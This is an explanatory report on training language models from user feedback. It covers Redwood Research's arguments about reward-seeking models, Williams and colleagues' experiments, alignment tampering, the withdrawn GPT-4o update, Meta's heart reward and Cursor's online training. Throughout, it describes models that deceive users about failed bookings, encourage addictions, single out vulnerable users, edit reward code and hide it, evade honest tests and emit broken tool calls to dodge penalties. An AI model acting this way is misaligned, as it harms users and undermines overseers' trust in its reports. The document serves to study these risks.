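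A large shared model can avoid this shortage by learning a rule that depends on the user. If 2% of a million users respond well to the remark, the model can learn the effect from 20,000 people. If their messages show that they are unsure of themselves, it can learn to make the remark only to people like them. A shared model may therefore be better than a personal one at learning to target a vulnerable group, although a personal model can adapt to quirks that nobody else has.

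### Choosing which version to release

Companies often run A/B tests, which serve each version of a product to a randomly chosen group of users and compare the results. OpenAI ran one before a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in 2025. These tests can act as an outer loop around training, even if the company trains each reply on that reply's rating.

Suppose two checkpoints of the assistant differ only in that one always makes the remark about tone and the other never does. After the first ten replies, each reply from the checkpoint that makes the remark loses 0.05 for its own remark and gains 0.02 from each of the previous ten remarks, so its average rating is 0.15 higher than the other checkpoint's. The company releases the checkpoint that makes the remark, even though training selected against the remark at every step.

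The checkpoint that makes the remark has the same advantage as the cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, because its earlier replies have changed the users it talks to. It would win even if the company compared only the ratings from the last day of the test. This assumes that the effects accumulate and that each user stays with one version. If the company moved users between versions at random, both versions would share the benefit, much as they do under Krueger and colleagues' rotation. But the company would then struggle to measure which version keeps its users, which is often what it wants to know.

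An A/B test between two checkpoints selects far less strongly than population-based training with 1,000 learners, and it can select only among versions that training has produced. If training on single turns has removed the remark from all of them, the test cannot select for it. Selection becomes stronger if a company tests many checkpoints and trains new versions from each winner. Engineers may also strengthen it over time by keeping the data and reward formulas that did well in earlier tests.

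### Reinforcement without a goal

The agent's policy in the prisoner's dilemma test was a single number that set its chance of defecting. The agent couldn't represent a plan or a reward, yet selection could still make it give up present reward for later reward. Training on live user feedback could likewise make a language model influence users even if it has no goal of influencing them.

Whether a model would come to pursue reward as a goal (reward-seeking) is a separate question, and the answer affects which kinds of tampering it could discover. A model acting from habit would repeat what training has reinforced, perhaps in new settings, but a reward-seeking model could also work out ways of getting reward that never occurred in training.

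Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that reward need not become a goal. In reinforcement learning, reward changes a policy by strengthening whatever led to the reward. If a robot receives reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its ability to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. The robot may later learn that a button delivers the reward, but training has not strengthened a tendency to press the button or think about reward. If the robot has come to care about clearing up rubbish, it has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead.

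Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce models that want reward, because it also selects for whatever reliably comes with high reward. If putting rubbish in the bin always brings reward, a robot that wants a clean floor gets as much reward as one that wants reward itself. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproducing, but people mostly want other things.

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, cites an objection from the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The answer depends partly on the algorithm. A program that calculates the expected reward of every plan and carries out the one with the highest has reward as its target by design. Everitt and colleagues' analysis of tampering assumes an agent that maximises reward in this way. Turner's argument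 mainly concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, which are common in training language models.

Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did at first. Pretraining data includes text about reward, so a model may already produce thoughts such as "this answer will score well" when reinforcement learning starts, and training can strengthen them. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that reliably prefers reward to doing its task. He also points out that most reported reward hacking is gaming, such as hard-coding the expected answers to a test, rather than tampering.

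A model trained on thumbs-up votes might flatter users out of habit or to get more votes, so flattery alone doesn't show that it seeks reward. Researchers could tell the model that nobody will record a vote on the conversation. A model that flatters out of habit would probably continue. One that seeks votes might stop, but it might also continue in case the statement was false, so continued flattery wouldn't rule out reward-seeking.

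### Why a model might come to seek reward

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, takes reward-seeking more seriously. Its *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that a single goal of scoring well could be simpler to learn than a separate set of habits for each task. Training would reinforce that goal on every kind of task. The goal also needs less reasoning than a hidden long-term aim, which the model would have to connect with scoring well before each action.

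The same reasoning applies to other goals that closely match what training selects for. Redwood Research calls models with any of these goals *fitness-seekers*.

| What the model pursues | How an assistant might behave |
|---|---|
| Reward for the current episode | Give up a good rating now for a better total later in the episode |
| Return on the current action | Choose each reply for the reward credited to that reply |
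| Influence in deployment | Accept a lower reward if that keeps it in use |

An episode here means all the actions that share a reward, which may cover several conversations. An action's return is the sum of the discounted rewards that follow it. If a model receives one undiscounted reward at the end of an episode, every action has the same return, so the first two goals in the table lead to the same behaviour. The two goals differ when training scores actions separately. An assistant that pursues return would leave out the remark about tone if training credits only the immediate rating, but would include it if training also credits the next ten ratings.

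The size of the episode also affects how much damage such a model could do. Redwood Research argues that a model scored on one small task has little chance to take control of anything before it is rewarded. A model that treats its whole deployment as one episode could benefit from a much longer plan.

A model that wants to stay in use may be harder to detect than one that wants reward. Redwood Research describes *honest tests*, in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its reward in an isolated setting. A model that wants reward for the current episode should accept if it believes them, while one that wants to be released would refuse to avoid detection. If developers keep retraining models until they all refuse, they may end up with models that want to be released, or with reward-seekers that no longer believe the offer. Choosing checkpoints by A/B test could also favour a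 model that wants to stay in use, if it knows enough about the test to act on that goal.

This case rests mostly on theory. Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative, says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, and expects real models to have mixed motives. It sees warning signs in current models that write test answers directly into code or play down problems with their work, but Turner's account could explain these as reinforced habits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August investigation by Redwood Research and the testing organisation METR. The investigation found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation in July had spent days trying to trick the program that scored them, although an evaluation normally measures a model without updating its weights.

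### How motives might shift during use

It isn't clear what a reward-seeking model with fixed weights would do after release, when it no longer receives reward. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), it might act as if it were still in training, fall back on its other motives, or reconsider what it wants. Its motives could also change during an unusually ambitious task, or after it hides a failure and then has to hide the cover-up. Redwood Research worries most about one copy of a model adopting a long-term goal and passing it to other copies through shared memory or weight updates.

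Live training might make such changes less likely. It gives a reward-seeker a clear reward to pursue and so less reason to reconsider its goals. It also keeps scoring the model's behaviour, which limits how far that behaviour can drift, though a model could still score well most of the time and occasionally act against its developers.

Redwood Research expects live training to make matters worse in other ways. Developers are likely to train against the misbehaviour they notice, which may leave the motive in place and teach the model to act on it less visibly. If they reward each action for its contribution to the success of the whole deployment, the model may come to treat all its conversations as one episode, and its many copies would then have a reason to work together. Redwood Research also considers a future model that maintains its own training software. It could be hard to stop it from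 subtly changing its own weights to reinforce its existing behaviour.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 LessWrong post in the series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, gives a more hopeful view of retraining. Continual learning means lasting changes to a system's weights or stored text during use. The post suggests that developers could correct an agent soon after it misbehaves in a new situation, instead of adding another instruction to its prompt. It leaves open whether methods that teach an agent new skills during use would correct its behaviour equally well. Redwood Research's warning applies here too, since a quick correction might remove only the behaviour that developers can see.

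### Does live learning make wireheading likelier?

A reader of the post was surprised that it left out wireheading, in which an agent takes direct control of its reward signal instead of doing the task. The reader thought wireheading was quite likely in agents that keep learning, because current agents so often hack their rewards in other ways. Subramani and colleagues agreed that they should have mentioned it, but thought it less central than the post's other topics.

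They gave two reasons. First, a model could have enough access to take over its reward during training, even if its developer keeps training and use completely separate. Second, an agent that keeps learning during use doesn't necessarily have access to its reward. But they accepted that continual learning makes wireheading more likely, because developers may give such an agent control of its own reward, or the agent may learn enough about the reward process to take control.

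The exchange contains no measurements, but it draws a useful distinction between how often a model learns and what it can access. A coding agent might be able to edit the program that scores it during ordinary training, before release. A chat assistant might receive new weights every two hours but have no access to the server that stores its ratings. It can still influence those ratings, because it talks to the people who give them.

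## What do models learn when experiments train them on user feedback?

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether small language models trained on votes from simulated users would learn to influence those users. The models learned to encourage addictions and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. In one test, a model also learned to identify the few users who would reward bad advice, while still advising everyone else properly.

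### A training loop with simulated users

Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model held a fresh set of conversations, and a second language model scored them from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the top-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up votes and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down votes, then trained the model on both groups before the next round. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, an algorithm that learns from single votes rather than from pairs. They stopped when the average score levelled off, and examined the version with the highest score because a company would probably choose that one.

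The simulated user was usually another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its prompt described what the user wanted and included a request for a rating from 1 to 10. The researchers turned the ratings into votes because models were very bad at imitating people who vote only occasionally. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. No run used the same one twice, so the model had to learn strategies that worked in new conversations.

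This design built in three of the five conditions for profitable tampering. The model talked to the users who scored it (shared setting), its replies could change the scores they gave (influence), and those scores trained its next version (return). Training credited each reply with the score of the whole conversation, so the design also met the condition of span, but only within conversations of one or two turns. Nothing in the design ensured discovery, because the model had to produce harmful replies on its own, against its safety training, before the algorithm could strengthen them.

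### What the model learned in each setting

In the therapy conversations, users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft, said they badly wanted to give in to it, and gave high ratings to replies that supported giving in. In one example from Williams and colleagues, a chef was tempted to take heroin before a food critic's visit, although he had promised his wife to stay clean after an overdose. The trained model told him it was a great idea. In later runs in which half the users rewarded such replies, the measured rate of harm reached 100% on the most dangerous topics. Across all topics, the rate probably could not have exceeded about 85%, because the model that judged harm often did not count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful.

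In the booking conversations, a user asked for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets. The booking tool always returned an error, which the user couldn't see, and admitting the error tended to lead to a bad rating. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead asked whether the trip was a good idea, or asked for more details as if it hadn't yet tried to book.

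Users in the advice conversations were undecided about doing something risky for the first time. A second model estimated how likely each user was to go ahead after reading the reply. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model being trained learned to leave out the dangers. It told one transplant patient that missing a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection would probably make little difference. This setting is the most like Bob's in Carroll and colleagues' example, because the first reply changes the state of the person who rates the second reply.

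In the political conversations, the user's question hinted at an opinion. The model often agreed with that opinion even before training, and after training it also agreed with extreme views, including a defence of political violence.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and under a simpler algorithm that trained only on the best conversations. Some of it carried over to other settings. For example, a model trained only on the advice conversations consistently lied about bookings.

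Williams and colleagues call these behaviors *feedback gaming* because they think "tampering" suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the user. Their term fits the therapy conversations, where the prompt fixed what each user would reward and the model only discovered it. The false booking reports are closer to input tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it, since they misinform the user about what she is rating.

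### Why 2% of users are enough

Not everyone with a gambling problem wants a chatbot to encourage it, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with most users rewarding sound advice. The minority who rewarded encouragement had profiles that described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else sound advice.

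Some made-up ratings show why this pays.

| How the model replies | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 7 | 4 | 6.94 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for the 2% only | 7 | 9 | 7.04 |

Targeting raises the average rating by only 0.10 (5 points for 2% of users), so a company watching the average might not notice. But the model can learn a different reply for each kind of profile, and in conversations with those users the difference is the full 5 points. Selecting the best conversations also helps the model learn to target. If a company ranked all its conversations together, every encouraging reply rated 9 would be in the top sixteenth, so such replies would be 16 times as common among the positive examples as among all conversations.

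In a forum post about the experiments, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers argue that the number of vulnerable users matters more than their share of all users. A language model can learn to talk about Paris even if less than 5% of its training data is about Paris, and it can similarly learn to exploit a small group of users if it sees enough examples.

The model also has to recognise who is in the group. With the ratings above, encouraging the wrong person lowers the rating by 5 points, so encouragement raises the expected rating only when the user is more likely than not to reward it. In one variant of the experiment, half the users were vulnerable and all users began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by what they wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and in 20% of the others.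 In the made-up example, encouraging users at those rates would still raise the average rating if half of them were vulnerable. If only 2% were vulnerable, it would lower the average by about 0.9 points, and a model that encouraged 75% of the vulnerable users would have to encourage fewer than 1.6% of the others to avoid lowering the average. Williams and colleagues expected the model's behaviour to shift with the size of the group for this reason.

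The model can tell vulnerable users from others when the cues are clear, even if those cues have nothing to do with gullibility. In another variant, vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned this pattern faster than it had learned to use gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had at first made it more careful. When the researchers removed the profiles and made the opening messages hard to tell apart, the model struggled with one turn of conversation but had no trouble with two. An assistant that remembers its users would have far more information for telling them apart.

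### Safety data and model judges

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. This made little difference, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. General examples of good behaviour evidently didn't outweigh the votes rewarding bad behaviour in these particular conversations.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point scale with a veto for any score above 2. They also tried training on the vetoed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best, and combining them gave less than the sum of their separate benefits.

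In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. A user who was told of a false booking would eventually discover that she had no hotel room, but she might never find out why the assistant had cast doubt on her trip. The judge allowed these responses even though it had access to the tool's error message and its instructions listed hiding such errors as an example of deception.

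The filter failed differently in the therapy and political conversations. The judge removed most of the harmful examples, yet the model still produced harmful replies, many of which the judge then vetoed. The researchers suspect that the model extrapolated from the remaining examples. Suppose a gambler rates "I see why you're tempted" above "Please don't go tonight". Neither reply is harmful, but the preference could teach the model to go further and say "Go and enjoy yourself". If this explanation is right, a developer can't make user feedback safe just by deleting the harmful conversations, because ratings of acceptable ones can also teach the model to give harmful replies.

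### What the evaluations missed

The researchers used public tests to measure sycophancy and toxicity in the trained models. The sycophancy tests check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences.

Test scores got slightly worse for the therapy and political models when every user rewarded bad behaviour. The model that had learned to target 2% of users scored the same as the original model, because the test questions contained no signs of a vulnerable user. Training on the advice conversations improved the sycophancy score, although the advice got worse. Mixing in safety data also improved a therapy model's scores, but the model remained harmful. A developer who relied on the tests might have concluded that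 the safety data had worked.

Another language model could spot the harm in the therapy and political conversations, but only when it read conversations like those used in training. An outside tester who doesn't know which users a company trained on may never find the cue that triggers the behaviour. In the comments on the forum post, one of the researchers guessed that the public tests would find much more if their questions included the vulnerable users' character traits.

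The researchers also asked a trained therapy model to write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme case, the model recommended a drug in 19 of 20 attempts even though the prompt said thousands of doctors were certain it would kill the user. Once, the model's stated reasons for supporting a man's drug use included keeping him "coming back to therapy". Most of the reasoning gives little sign that the model was pursuing ratings for their own sake, but it is weak evidence either way, because written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer and the prompt pushed the model hard to supply deep motives.

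### What simulated users can show

The most serious limitation is that the researchers built in the vulnerability that the models exploited. They told the simulated gambler to reward encouragement, made every booking fail, and gave users who took a harmful risk a pleasant experience. They acknowledge that parts of this are unrealistic. We therefore can't use the rates of harm to estimate how often a real product would cause it. But the researchers didn't build in the ability of safety-trained models to find these strategies by chance and use them only on the users with whom they worked.

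The simulation also supplied unusually many votes. Training used one conversation in eight, whereas Hong and colleagues found explicit dislikes in only 0.16% of real sessions. In a million conversations, 20,000 would involve the vulnerable 2%. Those conversations would yield 2,500 votes at the simulation's rate, but only 32 if thumbs-up votes were as rare as those dislikes. Scarce votes would probably slow this kind of learning rather than prevent it, because a very large product could make up the difference with more conversations or by learning from users' follow-up messages.

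Williams and colleagues didn't use real users because repeatedly deploying such models would have been expensive and perhaps unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues, also from 2024, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. That study supports the general mechanism, but the stakes were lower and the models didn't target particular people. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. With users, it often has the whole conversation and sometimes a stored profile.

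The experiments cover influence that is rewarded almost immediately, so they provide little evidence about slower kinds. They don't show whether a model would learn to make a user more dependent now to get better ratings next month. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm didn't increase much beyond what one or two turns had produced. They attribute this to their algorithm and expect better ones to make manipulation more effective.

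### When a bias comes with the better answers

*Alignment Tampering*, by Hahm and colleagues, shows how a model can shape its training data without influencing any user. They trained the model Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a helpful answer that kept mentioning "AI" or an unhelpful or harmful one that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst.

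In 41% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. When two answers had similar content, the judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without the word 79% of the time, so it wasn't choosing answers because they mentioned "AI". When twenty human raters judged answers to 1,000 prompts, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI" in 36% of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 1.3%. A ranking records which answer is better but not why, so a reward model trained on these pairs learned to favour the word as well as quality.

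Before this training, 19% of the model's answers to test prompts mentioned "AI". Afterwards all of them did, whether the researchers used reinforcement learning with the reward model or trained directly on the pairs. Simply generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest score raised the rate from 20% to 60%. That last method also strengthened all nine of the other biases they tested:

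- propaganda for sexism, populism or militarism
- promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike
- a tendency towards self-preservation, acquiring resources or improving its own reasoning

The effect depends on how much better the biased answers are than the unbiased ones. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the bias from 11% to 33% when biased answers were only slightly better, and didn't raise it when they were no better. Hahm and colleagues had made the gap large by asking for the unbiased answers to be harmful, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such a link between bias and quality.

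They also found that the bias grew when they selected answers with four independent reward models, none of which favoured the word "AI" in itself. If a model's good answers all share a bias, selecting good answers will also select the bias, even if the reward model doesn't favour it. Much of the effect therefore doesn't depend on the model corrupting a reward function.

In a separate test, the researchers took two models with no link between quality and bias and trained them on the first model's preference data. The share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. These increases are much smaller, but they matter for companies that train a new model on reactions to an old one, because the new model can pick up a bias it never had. In another test, it was enough for 5% of the preference pairs to link the bias with quality.

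None of this requires live users, because the influence comes from the answers the model supplies for comparison, and paid raters or another language model can compare them before release. The design guaranteed two of the five conditions, influence and return. It didn't need a shared setting or a long span, and the model didn't have to discover the pattern because the researchers trained it in.

Methods that reduced the bias usually also limited how much the answers improved. Hahm and colleagues repeatedly collected new preferences and retrained the reward model, and by the fifth round both the bias and the quality of the answers were increasing much more slowly. Two reward models designed to resist reward hacking limited the bias to 59% and 67% of answers, but the resulting answers beat the original model's only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third design, the answers beat the original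 model's more than 90% of the time, but the bias reached 100%. A method for detecting the two kinds of answer had a false-positive rate of 56%.

Judges can also pass on their biases. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased judge can influence a neutral model just by choosing between answers, even when the answers have nothing to do with the bias. Checking the text of the answers wouldn't reveal this influence.

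### From flattery to editing the reward code

In an earlier experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a curriculum, a series of tasks that began with flattery and led towards more serious ways of gaming a score. They wanted to know whether a model that had learned the earlier tricks would go on to edit the code that computed its reward when given the chance.

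*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) reports that the model tampered with its reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those, it also tried to hide the tampering. The curriculum made discovery easier, and access to the code gave the model apparent influence over its reward in the same setting where it worked. But tampering brought no return because, as Hahm and colleagues point out, the files the model could edit played no part in its training. There was also no later reward for training to credit, so the span condition wasn't met either. The experiment shows that a habit of gaming scores can occasionally extend to tampering, but not how often a model would tamper if tampering were rewarded.

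Ozer and colleagues describe two later studies. In one, models that learned to exploit the rewards on coding tasks also became misaligned more broadly, and attempted sabotage in 12% of cases in a test based on safety research. The other, however, found no evidence that reward-seeking models pursued reward beyond the current episode, which a model would have to do to deliberately cultivate users for later ratings.

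## What happened when OpenAI, Meta and Cursor trained on users' reactions?

Three companies have described what happened when they trained language models on users' reactions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model too agreeable. Meta tested chatbots that it had rewarded for replies likely to get a heart reaction. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, retrained its coding models several times a day and found that one of them had learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work.

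### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives the fullest account of the update. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates each answer on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the finished model behaves. Engineers usually test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them into one update.

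The April update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Two changes that are harmless separately can together make a flattering answer outscore an honest one. In a made-up example, the honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on votes, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If votes count for a quarter of the total, the honest answer still wins by 0.725 to 0.675. Now suppose another change makes the primary signal worse at spotting flattery, and it gives the flattering answer 0.7. Without the votes, the honest answer wins by 0.8 to 0.7. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.75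 to 0.725.

OpenAI said that each change "may have played a part" and that the votes had probably amplified the shift, but it did not establish that the votes caused the problem. It didn't report training an otherwise identical version without the new reward, which would have isolated the effect of the votes. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Its shorter statement from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

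Before the release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the measurements over the testers' impressions.

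The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared, because OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and training had just rewarded the model for getting thumbs-up votes. A good result could mean that the answers were better, or only that the model had become better at winning votes. The testers judged the model by a different standard, so they could notice a problem that didn't show up in the votes.

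OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

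OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These changes should make a repeat easier to catch, but they don't stop training from rewarding flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement promised to adjust training to steer the model away from sycophancy, but gave no details.

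### Pleasing a user and changing her judgement

Flattering a user to get a good rating differs from tampering with her judgement. If the woman with the weak business plan already gives any praise a thumbs-up, a model that learns to praise her is only gaming her preference. The praise becomes tampering if it convinces her that the plan is sound, and she gives a thumbs-up because she now thinks the answer was accurate.

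A compliment can both please users and change how they judge answers. OpenAI's account contains no evidence on whether the update had the second effect. The training it describes also left little room for tampering, because the new reward came from a fixed record of votes that ChatGPT users had already cast.

A model can also harm users without tampering, for example if its encouragement leads someone to quit a job on impulse. The harm is the same whether or not it affects a vote.

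### Meta's reward for "Love"

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained models to earn more of these hearts. Only about 0.1% of replies got one, but Meta AI has enough users to provide plenty of examples. Hearts are also clearly positive, and they were linked to users coming back. If a user's share of loved replies on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This is only a correlation, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

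The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. Given one loved reply and one other, it ranked the loved one higher about 85% of the time. They also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that those versions had produced in A/B tests. Han and colleagues suggest using the scores to help decide which models to release, which would make the scores part of an outer loop.

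They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three had the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but the weight on the predicted chance of a heart varied. Each version received at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Weight on Love | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Replies containing "bye" |
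|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | None | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

At a baseline of 0.1%, these increases raise the number of hearts per million prompts from about 1,000 to 1,097 and 1,280. The evidence for the smaller increase is weak. Han and colleagues calculated that a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, but they treated every prompt as independent. They had assigned whole users, rather than individual prompts, to versions, and some people give hearts far more readily than others, so the uncertainty is probably larger than they calculated.

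The helpfulness score fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, and both versions gave slightly more unsafe answers, although Han and colleagues say that helpfulness and safety were maintained alongside the 28% increase. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users rarely love a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem.

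The trained models also learned to say goodbye. People often left a heart at the end of a conversation, and a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting. The aggressive version sometimes answered a series of unclear messages with repeated farewells.

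Using "bye" more often is gaming, because the models copied something that often accompanied satisfaction without doing more to satisfy anyone. But it can't explain much of the 28% increase. The aggressive version used "bye" in about two more replies per hundred than the baseline. If those replies were twice as likely to get a heart, they would raise the total by only about 2%.

Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone. Replies stayed about the same length but were more positive and had more exclamation marks. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. A heart in these conversations could come from a user who felt better or from one who was growing dependent on the chatbot, and the reward would be the same. The reward model also distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual answers, so Han and colleagues considered it useful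 mainly for improving tone.

They limited the gaming by keeping the weight on hearts low. They also suggest rewarding a model for hearts only when its answer scores well for helpfulness, so that a goodbye would earn nothing unless the conversation was really over.

### How Cursor Tab learns when to make a suggestion

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit whenever she types a character or moves the cursor. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer can press Tab to accept a suggestion, but a bad one interrupts her work, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

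Cursor wanted Tab to avoid making suggestions the user probably wouldn't accept, rather than rely on a second model to filter them out. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains the idea with three rewards.

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| Tab shows a suggestion and the user accepts it | +0.75 |
| Tab shows a suggestion and the user rejects it | −0.25 |
| Tab shows nothing | 0 |

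If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The average reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance gives an average reward of 0.15, while showing one with a 10% chance gives −0.15, so Tab does better to show only the first. Cursor can move the threshold by changing the rewards. For instance, +0.6 for acceptance and −0.4 for rejection would raise it to 40%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can go on to make others elsewhere in the code.

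Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions. This is good evidence that the reward taught the model when not to make a suggestion.

Acceptance can be hard to measure. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes a different edit. Someone who spends eleven seconds checking a suggestion therefore counts as rejecting it, which favours code that looks right at a glance. Jain doesn't say what rule Cursor uses.

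Tab could in principle raise its acceptance rate by leading people to write repetitive code, because their next edits would then be easier to predict. But training hardly reinforces this. The update formula Jain uses averages the reward over states of users' code and assumes that changing the model doesn't change how often those states occur. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to make programmers predictable is mostly hidden from Tab, though choosing between checkpoints by their results could reveal it.

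### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does much longer jobs than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code in response to written requests. Cursor trains it mainly on simulated programming tasks, but simulating the person making the requests is much harder than simulating their computer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how the company also trains it on real users' reactions.

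Cursor first collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from sessions with the current checkpoint. It turns users' reactions into rewards and uses them to update the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench. If it finds no significant drop in performance, it releases the checkpoint and can start again. The cycle takes about five hours.

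Because the cycle is so short, all or nearly all of the data is on-policy. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would make training harder and make it more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data, the reward is so noisy that each update needs a large batch of sessions.

Cursor reported an A/B test of Composer 1.5 among people using Auto, a setting that chooses a model for them. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't report how many people took part, how long the test ran or how uncertain the figures are. Kept edits and follow-up messages are also the kinds of reaction that Composer's training uses as reward, so they aren't an independent check on whether its work improved.

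### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned to produce broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. A tool call is an instruction to another program, such as a request to read a file. Cursor had been discarding any example that contained an invalid call, so failures on those tasks never counted against the model.

Suppose Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding at a task, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure, so that a real attempt has an expected reward of −0.6. A broken call removes the example from the training data, which has much the same effect as a reward of 0.

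Discarded examples can't reinforce anything directly, so the habit probably grew because penalties made real attempts at hard tasks less likely. The probabilities of all the model's options must add up to one, so something else had to become more likely, and broken calls could gain because no penalty ever reduced them. Jackson and colleagues don't describe the mechanism. They write that Composer broke the calls "deliberately", but this explanation doesn't require the model to have planned it.

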